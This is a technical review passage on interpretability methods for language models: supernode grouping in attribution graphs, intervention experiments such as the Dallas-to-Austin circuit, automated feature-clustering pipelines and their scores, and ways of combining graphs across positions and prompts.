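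Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor M. In each layer ℓ of the range, replace the MLP output y_ℓ with y_ℓ + (M − 1) × Σ a_i d_iℓ. The sum runs over the members of the supernode, a_i is the recorded activation of member i, and d_iℓ is the vector that it writes to layer ℓ.
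3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and run the remaining layers, with the attention patterns still frozen.
4. Add up the activations in each of the other supernodes and express the total as a fraction of its original value.

Setting M to 0 removes the supernode's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues used −1 for the acronym, which replaces the contribution with its opposite. The change cannot affect MLP outputs inside the range, so knock-on effects appear only in later layers. An alternative, iterative patching, also recomputes the features inside the range. This captures the knock-on effects there, but errors build up because the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Hanna and colleagues' software offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

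The choice of layer range affects the result. The "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the "say" features keep their original activations and the experiment misses most of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers for each supernode and reported the one that reduced the output's logit most. Their figures therefore show that the predicted kind of effect exists, but probably overstate its size for a typical choice of layers.

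In the acronym graph, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for that word's initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Both results agree with the graph. However, suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output. "Say _A" contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_", and works mostly through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at a factor of −5 did affect the output. Supernodes with more members tend to respond more strongly to the same factor, so which features the analyst includes affects how important a supernode seems.

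On the Michael Jordan prompt, the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent. The graph shows two main paths. In the first, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sport and for saying the name of a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. In the second, the "Michael Jordan" supernode activates basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". When Ameisen and colleagues ablated either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode, the output changed a lot and the other supernode changed much less, as expected if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" supernode, halfway along the second path, also had a large effect.

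This is good evidence for the two paths but much weaker evidence that each group contains the right features. The experiment suppressed the name features, the celebrity features and the "synergy" feature together, and the result could look the same if only two or three of those features mattered. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is very coarse. They typically intervene on whole supernodes and check the direction of the effects, although the graph makes a prediction about every feature.

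### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known supernode diagram is the one Lindsey and colleagues drew for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Dallas" supernode promotes "Texas", and the "capital" supernode promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" each raise the "Austin" logit, both directly and by promoting "say Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive edges to the Austin features, so part of the signal bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

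They chose the labels and groups before measuring any interventions, so they could not keep rearranging the features until a test succeeded. The table lists their results alongside those from two sets of experiments on Gemma-2-2B. Hanna and colleagues ran one set, and Lin (2025) describes the other in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The second set used Neuronpedia, a website where people can generate and annotate attribution graphs.

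| Intervention | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes; the model names other state capitals | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Inhibit "capital" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The completion is not a capital | Lindsey and colleagues |
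| Inhibit "capital" | Gemma-2-2B | "Texas" | Lin |
| Inhibit "Texas" | Gemma-2-2B | "Albany" | Lin |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Sacramento" | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Gemma-2-2B | "Sacramento" | Hanna and colleagues |

The inhibition results fit the diagram, though Lin calls his own strong evidence rather than proof.

The replacement experiments are a harder test because the model has to give one particular wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. They did this in layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all of these features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" reached 30 per cent. Some of the remaining probability of "Austin" could come from the shortcut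 that bypasses Texas, or from Texas features that the analysts missed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also tried replacements that were not US states, and some of these needed larger activations. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Hanna and colleagues' published graph contains 22 feature nodes, 19 of them in five supernodes. "Texas" has six members, each from a different layer between 4 and 20. "Capital" has five, "state" has two, and the other supernodes are for capital cities (four) and for a preposition followed by a place name (two). "Dallas" appears only as an input token, whereas the diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "Dallas" features. The two models differ, so this may not reflect a disagreement between the analysts, but it makes the diagrams harder to compare supernode by supernode.

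### The time it takes and the choices it involves

Analyzing one prompt takes "approximately 2 hours for an experienced circuit tracer", according to an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast quoted in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). In a post of the same name, the project's developer recalls printing out activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them by hand over several days. Tan, Kabir and colleagues also estimate, in *Circuit Oracle*, that each graph takes hours of expert analysis. None of these figures is a timed measurement. By August 2025, according to Lindsey and colleagues' review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At two hours each, analyzing them all would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

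Much of the work is deciding, without a fixed rule, which nodes to leave out, which facet of a feature counts, how finely to divide a concept, and which layers and factors to use in the interventions. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* claims that different researchers arrive at inconsistent categories. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes are and leave readers to judge.

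The researchers had one chance to check their labels, in arithmetic, where they could plot when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labels to be worse in less clear-cut domains, such as distinguishing kinds of refusal. They also think groups such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" probably combine features that do different jobs at different depths of the network. If so, a group whose members share a general topic could still merge separate steps of a computation.

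The published diagrams are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their case studies from these successes. An analyst could spend the same hours on another prompt and have no diagram to test. Even the successful diagrams depend on what Arora and colleagues call "ad-hoc human interpretation" of each feature's role.

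## Can supernodes be found and named automatically?

Ameisen and colleagues tried to cluster features automatically, but no method gave them all the groups they needed. At least three newer pipelines now turn an attribution graph into named supernodes without anyone reading its features. They differ mainly in the evidence they use. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, compares where neurons get their input and which answers they promote. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, run each feature on a few extra prompts and sort the features by their responses. Their method first appeared in 2025, and the results below come from the June 2026 revision. Patel and colleagues have a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions.

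### Criteria for a good supernode

People had always grouped features by judgement, so there was no agreed standard for an algorithm to meet. Arora and colleagues proposed three criteria: members of a supernode should play similar roles on the prompts of interest, no supernode should contain most of the features, and features with opposite effects on the output should be in different supernodes. They needed the last criterion because they often saw neurons with similar inputs push the output in opposite directions. It resembles the sign rule that analysts apply by hand.

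Patel and colleagues instruct the language model to form groups that have a clear connection to the prompt or the answer. It should keep features for a concept apart from features for saying it and from features that suppress it, and it should usually leave features for punctuation, prepositions and sentence structure ungrouped. How finely it should divide a topic depends on the prompt, so on the Dallas question the neighbouring southern states might share one supernode while Texas has its own. ADAG has no criterion for relevance, and its graph for the Dallas prompt contains a cluster about Iowa.

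Birardi and Paulo ask whether a group does what its label suggests. If a supernode stands for Texas, amplifying it while suppressing the supernodes for another state should lead the model to answer "Austin". This is a stricter test than whether a group is coherent and well named, because such a group can still have little effect on the model.

### How the pipelines build their groups

Arora and colleagues mostly work with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their nodes are MLP neurons. They argue that the usual evidence for a label, the texts on which a feature is most active and the tokens it directly promotes, is too local. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often affect predictions at later positions. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to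 a prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt, with two lists of numbers. The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each prompt token. The output contribution estimates how much the neuron added to each candidate answer's logit. Both estimates multiply a value by a gradient, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to small changes in another.

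To compare two neurons on a prompt c, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and of their output contributions. This is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. Let A_c and B_c be the two similarities, with negative values replaced by zero. The overall similarity of the neurons is

S = (1/n) × Σ_c 2 A_c B_c / (A_c + B_c),

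where the sum runs over the n prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit. If there are no such prompts, S is zero. Each term is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects on the output are opposite, the score for that prompt is zero however similar their inputs are.

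Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups. It treats S as the strength of the links in a network of neurons and computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2),

where S is now the whole table of similarities, I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every neuron k coordinates. Neurons joined by strong links, directly or through other neurons, get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm, k-means, splits them into k clusters. Arora and colleagues choose k by hand. They used 64 clusters for a set of questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

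To name a cluster, ADAG gives its average profile to one language model, the explainer, which proposes descriptions. A second model, the simulator, predicts the profile from only the prompts and a description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. It does this separately for inputs and outputs, and another language model condenses the two descriptions into a short label such as "Dallas Texas".

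Probe prompting names a feature based on its activity on other prompts. Birardi and Paulo use Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes, which are sentences of similar form that mention these concepts. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline records how active each feature is at every token of every probe. One feature in the Dallas graph peaks on "is". On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and it is most active on a "the" right before "capital". The pipeline therefore names it "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector for "is".

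A fixed sequence of rules assigns each feature to one of four roles, and the first rule that fits applies:

1. A dictionary feature peaks on the same token in at least 80 per cent of the probes and has only one distinct peak token.
2. A say-X feature responds much more strongly to function words, such as "is", than to any content word, and lies in layer 7 or later.
3. A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt, with no sharp peak.
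4. A concept feature responds mainly to several related content words. This rule also takes in the remaining features from the first four layers.

The pipeline excludes features that fit none of these rules and features whose role or name changes too much between probes. It names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they peak, and say-X features after the nearest content word within seven tokens. It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode.

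Anyone who disagrees with an assignment can find the threshold responsible and change it. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on pilot circuits, and the rules depend on a list of 87 English function words. A French prompt produced incoherent results until they added French words to the list. The rules are also based only on when a feature is active, not on its effect on the output. A feature that suppresses "Austin" just before the word appears could therefore get the same "Say (Austin)" label as one that promotes it. ADAG's formula and the instructions written by Patel and colleagues both guard against this.

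Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would work. They used GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, to describe each feature from five texts on which it is active and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and leaves irrelevant features out.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group.
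3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585. The language model receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, but not a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges, so it groups features by what they tend to mean and not by how signals flow through the graph.

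### What the scores measure

Each pipeline comes with its own scores, and a high score on one kind of test doesn't imply a high score on another.

| Score | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster balance, silhouette, share of opposing pairs | Arora and colleagues | Cluster geometry: whether the groups are even in size, compact and free of opposite effects |
| Simulator correlation | Arora and colleagues | Label accuracy: whether a description predicts the group's average profile |
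| Feature detection, text detection | Patel and colleagues | Label coherence: whether a label picks out the group's members or the texts that activate them |
| Ablating or doubling a group | Arora and colleagues, Patel and colleagues | Causal effect: whether the group changes the answer |
| Entity swap | Birardi and Paulo | Causal effect specific to the label: whether the group produces the answer that its name implies |

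### The shape of the clusters

Arora and colleagues compared several clustering methods on the questions about capitals. Balance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, so lower is better. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The last column gives the share of same-cluster pairs whose two members contribute to the output with opposite signs for every candidate answer. Each cell gives the value for 16 clusters and then for 64.

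| Method | Balance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negative values set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, without the rescaling by D | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, negative values set to zero, without the rescaling by D | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
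| k-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

ADAG's method almost eliminates opposing pairs and keeps the clusters fairly even. The simpler methods that join the two lists into one do badly on every measure, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing inputs and outputs separately. The rescaling by D matters more for balance than the choice of mean. But the clusters aren't compact. A silhouette score of 0.19 means that many neurons are nearly as close to another cluster as to their own, and two of the rejected methods scored higher with 64 clusters. The score is also computed from the same profiles that ADAG clusters, so it can't show whether the profiles capture the right kind of similarity.

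Birardi and Paulo checked their four roles by looking for clusters in their own data. They took about 8,000 features from four sets of prompts, described each by its six measurements, and ran standard clustering algorithms. The criteria for choosing the number of clusters favored 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method. When they forced the data into four clusters, these agreed only moderately with the rules. The adjusted Rand index was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Within single sets of prompts, it ranged from 0.24 for questions about paintings to 0.60 for questions about products. They conclude that the four roles are a deliberately coarse grouping of a finer structure. The dictionary role, for instance, seems to combine two populations of features.

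The exact thresholds seem to matter less. In an appendix test, moving any of the four main thresholds by 10 per cent changed the role of at most 1.5 per cent of the features, although the paper's list of limitations still describes threshold sensitivity as unmeasured. The test covered only role assignment, not the effect on later interventions.

### Whether the labels fit

Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with the ones people had made for 15 published graphs of Gemma-2-2B. In the feature detection test, a language model gets a supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the feature that belongs to the supernode. In the text detection test, it gets ten texts and has to pick the five that activate the supernode's features. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on the first test and 50 per cent on the second.

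The human supernodes scored 66.6 per cent on feature detection and 81.8 per cent on text detection. When the pipeline grouped only the 50 most influential features, which made its supernodes similar in size to the human ones, it scored 80.8 and 81.7 per cent. Random groups scored 22.1 and 54.7 per cent. With all features included, the pipeline's feature detection score rose to 93.4 per cent, and its average group grew from about 4 features to 26.

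The pipeline's supernodes and the human ones are therefore about equally good on text detection. The pipeline leads on feature detection partly because it groups features by their written descriptions, and the test measures whether those descriptions match. People also use the edges of the graph and a feature's role on the prompt, which the test doesn't score. The order of the feature detection scores was the same with two other language models as judges, but one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the human groups slightly higher than the pipeline's on text detection.

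Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with a human expert only on naming, using eight supernodes that people had already selected for the Dallas question. The simulator predicted input attributions about equally well from human and automatic descriptions (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 with the real values). It predicted output contributions better from the automatic descriptions (0.81 against 0.65), but part of that gap may be due to ADAG choosing the best of 20 descriptions for each supernode.

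Even labels that score well can be unstable. The paper's appendix lists the clusters for the capitals questions twice, with different short names. Cluster 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other, and cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Birardi and Paulo measured a similar problem by comparing the supernodes that the same features were placed in for two different prompts. For the capitals questions, 77 per cent of the features went into the same supernode both times, 16 per cent moved in a sensible way, for example from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and 7 per cent moved to an unrelated supernode. For questions about books, 40 per cent moved to an unrelated supernode, though they suspect that their keyword matching handles literary names badly.

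The Dallas question also tests whether a pipeline can find the intermediate step. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 100 questions of this form and found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the pipeline missed a relevant feature, and in the last the graph contained none. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can presumably work out that Dallas is in Texas, which might bias it toward finding a Texas group. Its instructions are to take names only from the feature descriptions. The intervention described earlier is a stronger safeguard, and it changed the probability of the right answer as expected.

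ADAG's clusters, by contrast, tend to merge the first two steps. Its labels include "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Las Vegas Nevada", whereas the hand-made diagrams show the city and the state separately. This may be because the attribution profiles describe only the input and output ends of the computation. A neuron for Dallas and a neuron for Texas both trace back to the token "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles can look alike even if one neuron feeds the other.

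The results also depend on the type of node. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on graphs of MLP neurons for the same 100 questions, it placed 21.6 per cent of the neurons in supernodes, compared with 60.2 per cent of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont supernode among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

### Whether the groups have the effects their labels suggest

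Arora and colleagues ablated each cluster in the Dallas graph by setting its neurons to zero. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 per cent. Without the cluster "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Removing "not[southern capitals]", which they had identified as a suppressing cluster, raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4 per cent. For 22 of the 25 clusters, the probability of "Austin" stayed between 94 and 99 per cent.

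Some of the best evidence for a label comes from a question whose correct answer is "Atlanta". The model tended to answer "Georgia". Ablating the cluster labelled "state name bias" changed the top answer to "Atlanta", while ablating any other cluster left it as "Georgia". Other labels fit less well. In Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, ablating a cluster called "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas question from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Arora and colleagues describe this cluster as a broad group for capitals, so the label was too narrow. In another study, they found that scaling certain clusters changed how often Llama gave harmful medical advice.

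The steering tables have no row for random sets of neurons, so it's hard to judge how unusual the large effects are. Birardi and Paulo included such controls in their entity swaps. They took a question about a city in one state, multiplied the activations of that state's supernodes by −2, and amplified another state's supernodes by a factor of 20, unless a search found a better factor. A swap succeeds if the model names the second state's capital. They let attention change during the swaps, which avoids the agreement with the graph that freezing attention builds in.

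Only the Dallas graph had published human-made supernodes, so Texas was always the target and each of the other 49 states was a source. The source's supernodes always came from the automatic pipeline.

| Features amplified for Texas | States successfully swapped, of 49 | Average number of features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-prompting supernodes | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human supernodes | 38 | 4.0 |
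| 200 most influential features | 1 | 200 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 | 21 |
| Human-selected features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The automatic supernodes did about as well as the human-made ones but needed roughly 24 times as many features. The main text describes the control that scored zero as random, but the appendix describes it as the human-selected features with their labels shuffled.

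A success in the first two rows means that at least one of several attempts worked. Each question involves three fields, the city, the state and the capital. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of these fields and searched for a good amplification factor. For the sets of most influential features, they also searched for a factor but tried only one combination. In an earlier version of the experiment, these features inherited the pipeline's labels, so the same seven combinations were available. In that version, swaps using the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features succeeded on 63, 69 and 82 per cent of the states, respectively.

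Birardi and Paulo discarded that version because it let the baseline use their labels, but it suggests that much of the advantage comes from choosing a subset of features by concept, and less from finding features that an influence ranking would miss. The shuffled labels had the same seven combinations and never succeeded, so more attempts alone are not enough. However, that control amplified very few features, so it can't rule out that more attempts help with larger sets.

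They then ran swaps between all pairs of states and in three other domains, where the task was to name the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of a painting's painter. The table gives success rates in per cent. The matched random sets have as many features in each layer as the supernodes but include none from a relevant supernode. The set of most influential features has the same total influence as the supernodes.

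| Domain | Pairs | All three fields | Best combination for the domain | Best combination and factor for each pair | Matched random sets | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 5.6 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

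The headline figure of 72.8 per cent therefore depends on choosing the best setting for each pair after seeing the results. A researcher who had to fix one combination in advance would succeed on at most 43.6 per cent of the pairs of states. For the states, searching for a better factor added only 3 percentage points, and choosing the combination added the rest. The random sets were also scored on their best attempt, but out of three draws instead of seven combinations of concepts. The figures for random sets are inconsistent, because an appendix gives a success rate of 4.6 per cent for single sets on the US states, which is higher than the 0.7 per cent for the best of three. Both are far below the rate for supernodes. The supernodes' lead is less certain for paintings, where they did not do significantly better than the most influential features on the 56 pairs that Birardi and Paulo could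 compare directly.

The rule for counting successes is also lenient. A swap counts as a success if the target's name appears anywhere in the continuation or if the first token forms part of the name. One swap from a painting by Georges Seurat to one by Claude Monet counted even though "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6 per cent and "Georges" remained the most likely. Birardi and Paulo applied the same rule to the controls, so it affects the absolute success rates more than the comparison between swaps and controls.

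Including more supernodes often made the result worse. For books, adding the supernodes for the character to those for the book and the author reduced the success rate from 66.7 to 5.6 per cent. Averaged over the domains, amplifying only the intermediate concept worked 28.5 per cent of the time and amplifying only the answer worked 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for amplifying only the entity in the question. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that features for the entity encode what the model reads, while the others encode what it should produce. This fits the hand-made diagrams, in which the supernodes for the input, the middle step and the answer serve different functions.

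Some failures revealed that a supernode was mislabeled. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", which suggests that the "Kansas" supernode contains features for cities in Kansas and not for its capital. Amplifying the company supernode for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, made the model more likely to say "Rift", the name of a headset, but no more likely to name the founder. These supernodes might still score well on a test of label coherence.

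The controls also showed that it is much easier to remove an answer than to replace it with a chosen one. Random sets removed the original answer in 74 to 88 per cent of the swaps, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the labelled supernodes. Removing the right answer is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right group. The random swaps also amplified unrelated features by a large factor, which may have caused much of the disruption. Setting neurons to zero is less disruptive, and most of ADAG's clusters had little effect when ablated. ADAG's most convincing results are still those in which a particular alternative appeared, such as "Texas" in place of "Austin".

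### Using the pipelines at scale

One reason to automate grouping is to search more graphs than people could read. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and a language model rated the annotated graphs for signs of unusual computation. They read the ten highest-rated graphs and found two interesting. In one, the model being studied continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes for rivers and streams although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but they did not test this with an intervention. An association between "North Fork" and rivers could produce the same features.

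None of the three papers compares its groups with those of another pipeline, and the published scores can't be used to rank the pipelines. ADAG's main results concern neurons in Llama, whereas the other two pipelines ran on Gemma with different transcoders, and each used different tests. Birardi and Paulo designed their swap test to accept groups from any source, so it could be used to compare the pipelines on a shared set of graphs.

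All three pipelines were tested on the questions about capitals, and two were also tested on addition. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. Of these, 65 per cent named digits or other tokens in the prompt, 29 per cent were about saying a number, and only 12 supernodes named any arithmetic mechanism. The supernodes still scored 87 per cent on feature detection in a sample of 20 addition graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, but not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

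Arora and colleagues found more informative clusters by running ADAG on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 18 + 24, one cluster is active mostly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when it is even. These clusters are probably more informative because ADAG compares the neurons on the sums themselves, whereas Patel and colleagues start from descriptions based on general text, which had also misled Ameisen and colleagues about arithmetic features. But when Arora and colleagues set each cluster to zero or doubled it, the model still answered 42. Doubling the cluster labelled "sums near 42" even made that answer slightly less likely than setting it to zero did (89.1 per cent against 93.8 per cent). The model may use so many overlapping rules for addition that the others make up for the loss of any one, or the clusters may be the wrong groups. The experiment can't distinguish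 these explanations because it steered the clusters one at a time.

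## How are graphs from single prompts combined into a circuit that covers many inputs?

Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by comparing their behaviour across 10,000 sums. An attribution graph, however, is exact only for its own prompt, because it holds the attention patterns, rescaling denominators and transcoder errors fixed at their values on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues liken it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it further away. On another prompt, the heads attend to different tokens, the errors change and other features become active, so Lindsey and colleagues had to run the Oakland prompt to find the features for California.

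A graph can even leave out the features that matter most on its own prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar entities suppress features for being unable to answer. The model may invent an answer because these "can't answer" features were switched off, but a graph normally contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and examining every feature active on at least one of the two. They say that circuit research should aim for units and connections that are valid on all inputs, and that their own graphs fall short of this.

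### Adding up positions and prompts

The simplest way to merge results is to add them, starting with the separate nodes that one feature has at different positions. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that represents a picture as 1,024 patches and its prompt as 512 tokens. Their raw graphs for a feature in the picture typically have about 10,000 nodes. They merge all the nodes of a feature f into one and sum its edges to the target t:

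Ā(f → t) = Σ_p A(f at position p → t).

Merging a feature's nodes across positions preserves the total input to the target. It reduces the number of nodes about 12-fold when the target is a feature in the picture and about 6-fold when it is in the text. Each merged node has a map of how active the feature was at every position. For the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the maps show that the features for "left" respond to the phrase about the house, so the merged graph still shows which object is on the left.

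Mazur and colleagues trace the full graph position by position and sum over positions only at the end. Finding a node's inputs takes a separate pass through the network, and they allow 1,000 passes per graph. Their algorithm starts at the target and repeatedly traces the nodes with the strongest links to what it has already traced. Suppose a feature contributes +3 at one patch and −3 at another. If they summed first, its edge would be zero, and the algorithm would never trace the feature or find its inputs. When they sum at the end, the edge is still zero and the activation map doesn't show the opposite signs, but the algorithm can still find the feature's inputs. Mazur and colleagues don't think cancellation limited the graphs they analyzed.

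Adding over prompts is harder because positions in different prompts don't line up. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that use a whole dataset to find a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers. These methods score an edge by how much the output changes when the edge carries its value from a different prompt. Most then add up each edge's scores over all positions and keep the edge at every position or at none. An edge with a small effect at many positions can therefore outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

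Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in two ways, by the sum of an edge's absolute scores over positions and by its largest absolute score at any position. The two lists of the top 1 per cent differed in 17.5 per cent of their edges, compared with only 3.6 per cent for lists made by the same rule on different subsets of the data. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel had an effect of about the same size.

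The position-aware method scores each edge separately at each position and includes the edges through which attention heads carry information between positions. On the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same number of tokens and so positions line up across prompts, its circuits were about as faithful to the model as position-blind circuits and had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

For prompts of different lengths, they introduce a schema, which is a list of named spans that every prompt in the dataset contains in the same order. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the span for the subject. In another prompt the two words "Black Plague" fill it. The score of an edge e from one span to another is

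g(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′),

where D is the set of prompts, x is one of them, and e′ runs over all the edges in x that lead from a token in the first span to a token in the second. To test the finished circuit, they translate each span-level edge back into its token-level edges in every prompt. In two models and on three tasks, the resulting circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than position-blind ones. Schemas that a language model wrote and applied did about as well as human ones.

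A schema partitions positions instead of features, and it has the same weaknesses. Effects can cancel within a span, and the choice of spans is a guess about which positions the model treats alike. In the indirect-object prompts, a schema that put the word "and" in a longer span could hide the cue that Kissane and colleagues found at that word. ADAG doesn't need to align positions across prompts because it averages the similarity of two neurons over prompts, but this determines only which neurons to merge, not how to combine their edges.

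### Weights that stay the same on every prompt

Another approach is to look for the part of an edge that doesn't depend on the prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) writes the edge between two transcoder features at the same token as a product:

A(s → t) = a_s × (d_s · e_t).

The activation a_s changes with the input. The vector d_s that the source writes and the vector e_t that the target reads are fixed after training, and so is their dot product. In a cross-layer transcoder, a source writes to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues add up the vectors d_sℓ for every layer ℓ between source and target:

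V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_sℓ) · e_t.

The virtual weight between features s and t covers only the signal that passes directly from s to t at one position. A signal that attention heads carry to another position also depends on the attention pattern, and one that goes through other features depends on their activations.

The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features write to and read from the same residual stream, so nearly every pair is connected by some virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together. The weight between such a pair can be large and still have no effect on what the network does. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game in their 18-layer model, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

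One remedy is to bring in data on how features behave together. The expected residual attribution averages the direct contribution of s over many tokens, counting only those on which t is active:

ERA(s → t) = E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s] × V_st,

where E is the average over tokens and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Features are often less specific when they are weakly active, so a second version weights each token by the target's activation:

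TWERA(s → t) = (E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t]) × V_st.

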